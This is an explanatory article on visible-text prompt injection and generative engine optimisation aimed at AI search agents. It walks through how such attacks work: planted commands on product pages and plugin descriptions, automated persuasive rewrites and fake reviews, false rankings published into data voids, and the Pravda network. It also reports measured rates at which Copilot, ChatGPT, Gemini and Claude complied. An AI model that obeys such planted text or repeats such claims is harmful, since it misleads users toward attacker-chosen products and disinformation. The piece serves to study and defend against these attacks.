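# Visible-text injection from search-optimised web pages, and why input filters miss it

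## How a web page ends up in an AI system's answer

A search agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads the results, and writes an answer or takes an action. Examples include ChatGPT when it searches the web, the AI Overviews in Google Search, and "deep research" tools that work through many pages before writing a report. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives, does the reading and writing. Its training stops at some date, so it needs search for this month's prices or last week's news.

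Anyone can publish a web page, and an author who expects search agents to read it can include a command for them to obey or a false claim for them to repeat. If human visitors can also see that text, it is a visible-text injection. Hidden-text injection uses text that people cannot see, such as white lettering on a white background or a comment in the page's code.

### One question, step by step

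Suppose the manager of a design studio with twelve staff asks a search agent which password manager the studio should buy. The product will store the passwords for all the studio's accounts, so a bad recommendation would matter.

The agent rarely sends such a question to a search engine unchanged. In an example from OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, for the narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025". If the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory, the query can also include saved facts about them. Google's guide for website owners describes a version called query fan-out, in which the model issues several related queries at once. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches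 for herbicides, for removal without chemicals and for prevention. The studio's question might turn into searches for the best password manager for small firms, for team prices and for past security breaches. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for search in its Claude models, a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more.

Next the search engine ranks pages for each query. This step predates language models, and Google tells site owners that its AI features still rely on its core ranking and quality systems. Google also says that an AI answer can use a page only if the page is in the ordinary index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short summary under a search result's title.

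The agent then receives a list of results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each result as four fields: an address, a title, a snippet and, where available, text extracted from the page. About 30% of the honest results stored for the paper's experiments had a snippet but no extracted text, because of paywalls and measures against automated copying. For those pages, the agent gets only a sentence or two about the source. Some agents can also open a page and search within it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists these as separate actions from the search.

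All of this goes into the model's context window, the text the model can take into account when it writes. Anthropic's basic search loads every result. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run a small program that keeps only the relevant parts, which saves money and space. Because the program filters for relevance, a page written to answer the studio's question will usually get through even if it is deceptive.

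The model may now search again or stop and write. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, describe the whole sequence as a chain of functions. One model turns the question into a set of queries, a search engine returns ranked sources, a second model summarises each source, and a third writes a response with citations. Working systems merge or skip some of these stages. In their experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues left out the summaries and gave the text of the top five Google results directly to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time.

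The citations in the finished answer are an incomplete record of what went into it. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more pages than it cites. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes sources that an answer cites without using and sources that it paraphrases without a link. So the studio's manager could check every link in the recommendation and never see the page that influenced it.

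Outsiders can introduce their own words at several points in this process, most obviously in the body of the page. Site owners also write the page's title and the description from which a search engine may take its snippet. Chen and colleagues tested pages whose snippet carried a false claim while the page itself stayed neutral. Once a product's name appears in the first batch of results, the agent may well run a follow-up search for that name, and the product's maker is likely to have written much of what it finds.

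### One stream of tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes an answer, its context window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system message), the user's question, a description of the available tools and the search results. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes how all of these become tokens in a single stream. The model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it.

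Other systems once had a similar fault and largely got rid of it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. In the 1980s a new signalling standard moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. SQL injection is a closer parallel. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value, even if it looks like a command.

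Databases handle commands and values differently, and a parameterised query keeps them apart. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that this makes the comparison with SQL injection misleading. A language model only predicts the next token, without separating instructions from data, so he says prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has.

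Developers mark the parts of a prompt and train models to give the system message more weight than a web page. David C grants that these measures make an attack harder, but argues that they impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not contain. A well-trained model will probably treat a sentence in a search result as something to report on, but this is not guaranteed, and the attacker can keep rewording the sentence.

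The mixture is also useful, because the studio's manager needs the agent to act on what it reads. If a price page refers to a second page for team discounts, for instance, the agent should open that page. An agent that took no direction from retrieved text would be safer but much less useful.

### Injection and optimisation

The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks in which a user types text that overrides a developer's instructions. According to Rijo, the security firm Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection". In both cases the attacker and the user were the same person.

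*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) distinguishes prompt injection by the user from indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and the hostile text arrives in a document that the system fetches. The paper describes how an attacker can put the text on a public page and use search engine optimisation to get the page retrieved. Greshake and colleagues also tested indirect injection on a live product, Bing Chat, which at the time could read the page a user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. In some attacks, the manipulated model then ran further searches for evidence to support the injected claims.

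Search engine optimisation, or SEO, is the practice of writing, arranging or promoting a page so that search engines rank it higher for chosen queries. Most of it is legitimate. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) contrast techniques that search engines recommend, such as descriptive web addresses, with "black-hat" ones that they forbid, such as stuffing a page with keywords or building networks of sites that exist only to link to one another. A page that uses either kind of technique is search-optimised.

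Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, targets a later step, the writing of the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in November 2023 for rewriting a page so that AI-generated answers make more use of it. They needed a new measure of success because an answer doesn't rank its sources. Their simplest measure is the share of the answer's words that are in sentences citing a given source. If the agent writes 200 words for the studio and 60 of them are in sentences that cite only one vendor's page, that page has a visibility of 0.3. When a sentence cites several sources, its words are divided equally among them. A second version gives less weight to later sentences, on the grounds that fewer people read that far. Aggarwal and colleagues reported that rewrites of this kind increased visibility by up to 40%.

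GEO and injection both change the text that the model reads. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* distinguishes them by whether the text is true, whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, whether the author discloses what needs disclosing, and whether the page contains hidden instructions. It doesn't use the wish to be visible as a test, because honest and dishonest authors share it. Google judges by purpose, and counts mass-producing pages for every variant of a query as spam when the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Both standards are harder to apply than to state, because a reader of the page can't see the author's purpose and often can't tell whether the text is true.

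### Four pages the studio's agent might meet

In this hypothetical example, the studio's searches return four pages among the ordinary results. The products are invented, and all the text in question is visible.

The first is a product page for AlderPass. Most of it is normal sales copy, but it has a line near the bottom, in the same type as the rest, commanding AI assistants to recommend AlderPass and leave out its competitors. A human visitor would find the line odd and read on. This visible command is also an indirect prompt injection in the original sense.

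BirchPass has published what looks like technical documentation for software that compares password managers. It accurately lists supported browsers and export formats, along with a requirement that comparison tools register the customer's name and number of staff on BirchPass's site before quoting a price. The requirement has no technical purpose and exists to collect sales leads. But it resembles the instructions to software found in any manual, so the agent could treat it as part of its task and submit the studio's details.

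The CedarPass page is a calmly worded comparison article that contains no instructions. It includes the claim that CedarPass passed an independent security audit last spring, but no such audit took place. If the agent repeats the claim, its answer is wrong even though it has done what the manager asked, which was to read about password managers on the web and report back.

DogwoodPass did pass an audit. Its owner has rewritten the page using methods that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, replacing "many firms" with an exact customer count and adding a quotation from the auditor and a reference to the published report. Every statement is true. By the survey's tests this is fair optimisation, and it may help the reader. But the agent could still favour DogwoodPass over a better product whose maker writes worse web pages, and the manager would have no way of telling.

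An input filter checks retrieved text before the model reads it and removes or blocks what looks malicious. It could catch something on the AlderPass page but would find much less on the other three. Models also lack a boundary between commands and data, and adding one would have a similar limit. A perfect boundary would stop AlderPass and probably BirchPass, but not the false audit, because a claim on a web page is data and the model would be using it as data. Nestaas and colleagues reached a similar view from their experiments. In some cases, promotional text with no explicit instruction was enough to shift a model's choice, so a successful defence against prompt injection might not be sufficient.

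Hidden text is easier to detect than visible text because software can look for a mismatch between what a browser displays and what the page's file contains. None of the four pages has such a mismatch.

### What the attacker controls, and how researchers keep score

The person behind such a page is in a weak position compared with most attackers in computer security. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who can publish any number of pages, choose their wording and descriptions, and aim them at a group of related searches. This attacker can't change the search engine's ranking rules, the agent's system message, memory or settings, or the content of government sites, university sites and Wikipedia. The limit on sites is a simplification, since ordinary users can post on many well-regarded ones. The motive may be money or, as Nestaas and colleagues add, ideology.

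Getting the page in front of the agent is therefore a real obstacle, and much of the research skips this step. Chen and colleagues assume that at least one of the attacker's pages appears for every targeted search, and insert it into stored results themselves. Nestaas and colleagues mostly told the search engine which site to look at. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) points out that several GEO benchmarks put the rewritten text directly into the model's input beside a fixed set of rivals. There are good reasons for this, such as not polluting real search results. But the resulting rates apply only once the page has reached the agent, so to get the risk for an actual user, one has to multiply them by the chance that it does.

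Fan-out raises that chance. Suppose a page has a 5% chance of appearing in the results of any one search on its subject. If an agent made ten searches with independent results, the chance that the page would appear at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Results for searches on one subject overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

Studies of these attacks often report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does or says what the attacker wanted. They define success differently, and a page can be retrieved, or even cited, without changing the recommendation. Chen and colleagues count only answers that endorse the attacker's product, as judged by another language model. When they hid a command in a page's code, it succeeded in 2 of 572 cases across thirteen models, a rate of 0.3%.

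The false positive rate is the share of honest pages that a filter wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, an agent that read a hundred honest pages for the studio would lose one on average.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious item higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not reflect how rare malicious pages are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still flag many honest pages for each malicious one it catches.

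## Invented cameras that AI search engines recommended

In 2024, Nestaas and two colleagues at ETH Zurich published web pages for cameras that did not exist, then asked live AI search products which camera to buy. They wanted to find out how far sellers could sway the answer by changing only the words on their own pages. They called the technique a preference manipulation attack. It uses text to make a model favour one product or source, or drop another, and it can target any system in which a model chooses among competing options. A user who asks about cameras still gets a camera recommendation, so the answer looks normal.

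### The camera test

The researchers put 50 dummy pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website. They tested Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot built on Bing search, and Perplexity, an AI search engine that lets paying users choose between models from several companies. The pages were too obscure to turn up otherwise, so the researchers named their site in the questions, which few real customers would do. Typically, they listed three well-known cameras and four invented ones and asked for a recommendation.

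Without an attack, Copilot recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of cases and the real ones, from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, in 57.9%. When the invented camera's page also contained a command to the model, its rate rose to 59.4%, while the rate for the real cameras stayed at 57.9%. The rates can total more than 100% because an answer can recommend several cameras. The unchanged rate for the real cameras suggests that Copilot recommended the fake one alongside them, not in their place.

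In one published answer, Copilot described several real cameras in some detail, then chose two invented ones. Its stated reason was that they "were highly recommended in the sources I found", but the researchers had written those sources.

In a second test, two invented cameras competed. When neither page contained a command, Copilot recommended both cameras every time. After one page added a command, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot had already been recommending that camera every time, so the difference came entirely from recommending the other less often.

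The researchers also ran one test without sending the search engine to an obscure page. Their lab's official website and its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, both rank in the top five results for the lab's web address. In a footnote on the GitHub page, they added a command to present GitHub as the only reliable source about the lab, and then they asked about the lab. The answer complied in every run in which the system had read the footnote: 8 of 8 with Perplexity's default model, 7 of 7 with Claude 3 Opus, 8 of 8 with GPT-4o and 5 of 5 with Copilot. GPT-4o never cited the official site, although it was the top search result. Claude 3 Opus cited it in five runs, but in four of them it did so to warn the user not to trust it. The samples are very small, but this test is closer to a normal search than the camera test is.

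A page may not need to rank especially high for Copilot to read it. Nestaas and colleagues asked Copilot questions about popular search terms from 2023 and checked how the pages it read ranked on Bing. In half of the searches, at least one of those pages ranked below tenth, which would put it past the first page of results for a person using Bing.

The command can also be on someone else's page. In a test with invented news outlets, one outlet's page carried a command that promoted a different outlet, the Nachmittag Post, and told the model to ignore the rest. This worked on Copilot at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for commands on a product's own page. But in 80% of the successful cases, Copilot didn't mention the page with the command. A reader who checked the citations would have found nothing suspicious, and the Nachmittag Post could have denied any involvement. The attack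 worked best when the command was on the last page Copilot read, so a high search ranking was no advantage.

### Plugins

The researchers repeated the experiment with plugins, which are outside services that a model can call, such as a flight search or a news feed. The model chooses between plugins by reading a short description of each one from its developer. This removes the problem of search ranking, because the model always receives the descriptions. The user often can't see why the model chose one plugin over another.

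Adding an attack to a news plugin's description made models up to 7.2 times as likely to choose it as its competitors. In some cases, the rate at which they chose it rose from 0% to over 90%. Claude 3 Opus normally picked a neutral plugin that claimed to collect news from many outlets, but an attack by a single-outlet plugin could override this preference. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin even without an attack.

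### Commands and persuasion

Nestaas and colleagues print an example page with its command in white letters at font size 1, which makes the attack a hidden-text injection. They note that the text doesn't have to be hidden. Hiding it keeps human visitors from noticing it, but the words mean the same to the model in any colour.

In search, explicit commands worked best, but sometimes greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was enough. Echoing the user's own words also helped. When the user asked for the best camera and the injected text called a product the best camera to buy, that product was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wording.

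With plugins, ordinary praise such as calling a service the best source of news had no effect, but wild accusations against competitors worked, including claims that they had taken part in human trafficking. Nestaas and colleagues say these accusations succeeded without any explicit instruction to choose the plugin, but the example in their appendix ends by telling the model to use only the favoured plugin. Their evidence that persuasion works without commands is therefore weaker than their evidence that commands work, at least for plugins.

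Nestaas and colleagues were also unsure whether the softer methods count as attacks, because they found no clear line between manipulation and legitimate optimisation. Suppose people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone" and a shop's page says that it sells the best and cheapest smartphones. A model is likely to recommend the shop, even if the claim is false. But matching a page to customers' search terms is standard advice in search engine optimisation, and search engine companies approve of it. To object to this page, someone would have to check whether its phones really are the best and cheapest. This ambiguity is a problem for any defence that learns to demote optimised pages. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) is about defending AI search against malicious optimisation.

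### Four sellers at once

If attacks work, competitors will copy them. To test the effect, the researchers had four invented products compete and added commands to between zero and four of their pages. As more pages contained commands, the products' recommendation rates fell overall. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by attacking, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if none had attacked.

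Their charts partly support this. Each step has a number beside it that the paper doesn't explain. The number seems to be the change in a seller's recommendation rate when that seller adds a command, for a given number of competitors who have already added one.

| Competitors already attacking | Bing Copilot | Perplexity, default model | Perplexity, Mistral Large | Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
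| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.05 |
| One | +0.32 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.17 |
| Two | +0.28 | +0.41 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
| Three | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.32 | −0.99 |

On this reading, the first seller to attack usually gains little for itself. This fits the two-camera test, where Copilot already recommended everything and the attack worked by hurting the rival. The second seller has good reason to respond, and the third does too on three of the four systems.

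The last row is a problem for the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, because on every system the fourth seller loses by joining in. The loss is almost total with Claude 3 Opus, where the recommendation rate falls by 0.99. The one honest product must have been recommended nearly every time while its three competitors attacked, and almost never once it attacked too. This matches the paper's observation that Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained commands. If this is what the numbers mean, the claim that attacking helps a seller however many others do it seems too strong. The last honest seller should stay honest, although by then the other three are already trying to manipulate the answer.

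The results for plugins were similar. When several plugins attacked, Claude 3 Opus went back to choosing the neutral plugin or chose none. With GPT-4 Turbo, each plugin still benefited from attacking, but the model selected them less often overall.

### Why the 2024 figures are history

Nobody can repeat these tests exactly. Until 11 April 2024, Copilot read at most 400 characters of each test page, so Nestaas and colleagues kept their pages and commands very short. After that date, Copilot received the pages in a different format with room for thousands of characters, and they report that the same code no longer gave the same results. They had told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024, and Microsoft changed Bing to counter them. The 59.4% therefore measures a product that was already changing when the paper came out.

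The experiment also did not cover the first half of a real attack, getting the page into the search results. Another group studied that two years later.

### Old search spam mostly fails

Spammers have been manipulating Google for decades, and it would be reasonable to expect their methods to work on AI search too. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested this with real spam. They ran 11,800 search terms through Google, saved the top 50 results for each, and used software to identify spam sites among them. From these they selected 1,000 pairs of a search term and a spam site that had ranked for it, with 200 pairs for each of five techniques:

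- semantic confusion, which mixes illicit advertising into legitimate text copied from elsewhere;
- redirection, which uses a weakness in a respected site to send its visitors somewhere else;
- cloaking, which shows the search engine a different page from the one that people see;
- keyword stuffing, in this case with popular search terms;
- link farms, or networks of interlinked sites.

They then ran each search term three times on each of nine AI search products. Four were commercial services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the smaller Komo) and five were open-source programs. An attack succeeded if the spam site appeared among the references of the final answer. On average, 99.78% of the attacks failed.

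The researchers also recorded where attempts failed. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 157 ended early because the product never ran a search. Of the remaining 843, all but about 15 failed at retrieval because the spam site was not in the results that the product collected. The site appeared in the references in about 2 of those 15. The models did some useful filtering at the end, but the spam rarely reached them.

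ChatGPT skipped the search for 75.8% of the terms, but in more than two thirds of those cases it had taken the term for a statement rather than a request to search, so not all of this was good judgement. Query rewriting also works against spam, though that isn't its purpose. When Chen, Hong and colleagues sent the rewritten queries back to Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam site. These sites had been built to rank for particular phrases, so even a small change in wording was often enough to remove them from the results.

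The sampling method probably adds to the effect. Every site had succeeded on one search engine with one exact phrase, so it would do worse with almost any other engine or phrase. Some had ranked as low as fiftieth, and an honest page at that position would often be missing from an AI answer too. The 99.78% is good evidence that old spam doesn't carry over to AI search, but much weaker evidence of how well these products recognise a bad page.

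The attacks' success rate also varied by product. Komo let through the most and was most vulnerable to semantic confusion. About 17% of the sites using that technique got past its retrieval stage, and roughly a quarter of these reached the final references, so a little over 4% of semantic confusion attacks on Komo succeeded. ChatGPT cited none of the 1,000 sites.

### Pages written for the model

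To test tactics aimed at AI search, the same team then made 450 websites for invented brands of one type of product, in nine groups of 50. One group was unaltered, and one used semantic confusion, the most successful of the old methods. The other seven each used a new tactic, such as predicting how an AI search engine would rewrite the user's question and including those phrases, adding more images, or halving the average paragraph length. The team left out commands to the model because earlier studies had covered them.

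If the tactics had made no difference, each group would have supplied about 11% of the pages that a product picked up. The pages with short paragraphs supplied 28% on Perplexity, 30% on Komo and 65% on GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool. On the same three products, the pages with predicted phrases supplied 20% to 24%, and the unaltered pages supplied 8% or less. But on Storm, an open-source program from Stanford, the pages with short paragraphs did worse than the unaltered ones.

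These percentages are shares of the successful attacks, not attack success rates. They can show that one tactic beat another, but not how often any tactic would work on a real user. The questions also restricted the search to the researchers' own domain, so the pages faced no outside competition. This part of the study excludes ChatGPT and Gemini because they refused to open the test sites. The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini, were old by 2026.

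Halving the length of a paragraph was the most effective tactic on most of the products. It is also strange to call this an attack, since it deceives nobody and may make the page easier to read. Nestaas and colleagues had the same difficulty with the smartphone shop.

### Letting a program find the words

Nestaas and colleagues used simple attack texts and didn't look for the strongest ones. Two studies from 2026 automated the search for better wording.

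In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 200 Amazon products in each of 15 categories and collected Amazon's top ten search results for each product. A model ranked each set of ten listings. The attacker had to move the last listing to the top by adding text to its description.

In the version whose text reads most naturally, one model drafts an argument for the product, and the program adds it to the listing and has the target model rank the products again. A second model compares the new ranking with the desired one and revises the draft. The cycle repeats until the rankings are close enough or the attempts run out. The added text can be a reasoned comparison or a fake customer review, written in the past tense as if by someone who had bought the product and compared it with others.

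The target models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. With no added text, the last listing never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept Amazon's order. With the most effective type of text added in each case, that listing reached the top five in 91.4% of trials, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%. Reasoned comparisons had more effect on GPT-4o and Claude 4, while reviews had more effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3.

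Jin and colleagues also checked whether the text looked unnatural by measuring its perplexity (unrelated to the search company), which is higher the harder the text is for a language model to predict. Ordinary listings scored around 30. A third type of attack, which used character strings found by mathematical optimisation on a smaller model, scored between 1,000 and 2,000, so a filter could catch it easily. The fake reviews scored only slightly above ordinary listings, and a perplexity filter strict enough to stop them would probably stop many real reviews too.

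The 80.3% result came from favourable conditions. The researchers gave the models the product lists directly, so the listing did not have to appear in live search results first. The program also tuned each text against the same model the text was meant to influence. A real seller could ask a chatbot the same question many times and adjust the page after each answer, but the competitors and search results would change from day to day.

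The second study is about tourism, where a high ranking can be worth a lot to a hotel or restaurant. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) used real web pages and changed one at a time. Their program had Claude search the web for a question such as the best places to eat in a city, and saved the full text of the pages it found. It then edited one page that already mentioned the target business and gave the whole set back to Claude in the same order. Since nothing else changed, any consistent change in the ranking should come from the edit. Claude's answers can still vary a little between runs, so the researchers tested the successful edits again.

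Each trial used one of 23 editing techniques, some visible to readers and others in places such as the page's metadata. An attacking model proposed an edit, Claude produced a new ranking, and a third model reported the business's position to the attacker. The attacker had up to 20 attempts per trial. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In fresh sessions, the winning edits worked again about 80% of the time on average.

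The design only works with a provider that lets researchers save the text of a page and later return an altered copy as a search result. Caville and colleagues found that neither OpenAI nor Google offered both, so they tested only Anthropic's models. They also can't say whether an edited page would still appear in live search results, and they cite recent work in which attacks that succeed when given directly to a model fail to get through retrieval and ranking.

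Their comparison of wording may matter more than the success rate. Plain statements that a business ranks first, and ready-made lists with the business at the top, generally worked better than commands, though the size of the difference depended on the model. Nestaas and colleagues had found the reverse for search in 2024. The two studies differ too much to show that models have changed, but better resistance to commands would produce this pattern. A "best restaurants" list that falsely ranks a restaurant first contains no command for a filter to find, and it looks like thousands of honest lists on the web.

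## False claims published for AI systems to repeat

In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested an invented ranking of this kind on real AI products. He published an article on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first and contained no command.

### A contest that never took place

Germain tells the story in Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Lily Ray, a search engine optimisation specialist, had told him that changing what AI products say could be as easy as publishing a blog post. He chose a silly subject to draw attention to the problem and because calling himself the best technology reporter might have been unethical. His list included real reporters, who had given permission, and some fictional ones. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT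 to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the trick took about 20 minutes. Germain's article credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which does not exist.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. Google did so in both the Gemini app and AI Overviews, in words very close to Germain's own. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it, but Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was better at rejecting false claims or just slower to pick up the page.

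The products must have found the page through live search, because the claim reached their answers quickly and no company retrains and releases a model overnight. Gizmodo describes companies collecting new pages and feeding them into their models unvetted, which sounds like training instead.

Germain's test is a useful complement to experiments in which researchers gave the model their pages directly, because Germain's page had to turn up in an ordinary search, and it did. However, it had very little competition. Gizmodo notes that Google's search-trend data for the topic is a flat line, so a single page could easily dominate the results.

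Germain also wrote a page about invented traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. During the interview, the podcast's host typed the subject into Google, and the AI Overview described two of the officers, including a sergeant in Portland who supposedly directed traffic with hoops. Two invented subjects show that the method can work, but not how often it does, or how a false page would do on a subject that people have already written about.

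Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to copy the trick by publishing an article that put her first at a later contest in Paris, but the AI product she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then, because several blog posts and his BBC article, which called the claim untrue, had repeated it. If he is right, an article that debunks a false claim can strengthen that claim in search, even though it warns people who read it properly.

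When Germain contacted Google and OpenAI, they said they knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later asked about hot dogs again and got different answers. Google's AI Overview said no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. ChatGPT first made up a hypothetical ranking of four other well-known journalists. When pressed for real information, it traced Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have corrected these answers, or their systems may have found the news coverage of the hoax.

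In May 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that the company wanted to clarify that its spam policies cover all of Search. Google says it was already enforcing these rules, according to *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026). The new wording gives Google a clear reason to remove a page like Germain's, but Google still has to find the page and work out that it is false.

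Germain found similar tactics in subjects where bad advice could do harm. A brand of cannabis gummies had got an AI product to say, falsely, that its sweets had no side effects. Questions about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts produced answers taken from the companies' press releases.

### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist. Researchers first used the idea to study search engines, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web.

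The hot-dog page shows how a void works. Germain's claim was about a contest that never happened, so honest publications had no reason to mention it, and at first no page contradicted him. Anyone who asked which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs was using the same distinctive combination of words as his title. A search engine returns the closest matches it has, and pages about real eating contests or about technology journalists match only half of that question. The model therefore received one page that answered the question completely and nothing that contradicted it. The search engine had found a relevant page and the model had summarised it, as they normally do.

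On a well-covered subject, a false page has to outrank established ones. Even if it does, the model will probably retrieve it alongside pages that contradict it. Germain therefore advises users that AI answers are reliable on Plato's main ideas, which many sources describe the same way, but not on product recommendations, breaking news or local restaurants.

A search agent can also enter a data void that its user never asked about. A follow-up search for CedarPass's security audit is probably a data void, even though the design studio's original question about password managers is not.

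### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is much larger than Germain's website. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies in dozens of languages. They are unrelated to the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and traced its administration to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

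The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers. The project suspects that the articles are meant for machines, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". Its researchers describe manipulating chatbots only as a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The low readership makes this intent plausible, but a badly run propaganda operation would also have few readers.

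NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, another assumed it was true and asked for details, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

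The headline figure of 33% is the share of answers that repeated a false claim, not the share that came from Pravda sites. The percentages imply that 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Only 56 answers linked to false stories on the network, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Two of the chatbots don't cite sources, which accounts for some of the 95. The network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could also have found the same claim in Russian state media or on social networks.

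### The second audit

Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller audit on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 yes-or-no questions. They ran each question four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

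| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious prompts in equal numbers | Yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

The audits' results differ much less on links than on false answers. The share of answers that repeated a false claim was almost seven times as high in NewsGuard's audit as in Alyukov and colleagues', but the share with Pravda links was only one and a half times as high. Both audits found that chatbots sometimes retrieve the network's pages, but in Alyukov and colleagues' audit only 4 of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Of the other 30, which all rejected the claim, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and ten presented the matter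 as a conflict between reports.

The best evidence for data voids comes from two questions that differ by one word. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that Western media have covered and debunked many times, and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. When they asked the same question about Armenia, Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers. None of the answers about well-known claims linked to Pravda.

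The researchers conclude that the Pravda links reflect gaps in reliable information rather than successful grooming. This conclusion is less secure than a sample of 416 answers suggests, because repeated runs mostly gave the same result. Copilot's eight links about Armenia, for example, are closer to one observation than to eight. Five of the 13 questions produced any Pravda links, and none of the three about well-known claims did. Five questions chosen at random would miss all three about one time in five. The paper's regression finds a significant effect of obscure questions, but it treats every answer as a separate observation.

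Data voids also explain the links better than they explain the false answers. Gemini endorsed a false claim in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, giving 14 of the 21 such answers in the audit, but it never linked to Pravda. It may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely because different chatbots made the same mistakes and none invented web addresses, but they didn't test for it. Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons on average, against 3% to 4% for the other three chatbots.

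### How the questions change the rate

Both audits could be right about the same chatbot. Suppose it repeats a false claim in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 35% of answers to leading questions and 60% of answers to prompts designed to produce misinformation. With these invented rates, an audit that used equal numbers of each type of prompt would report 33%, while one that asked only neutral questions would report 5%.

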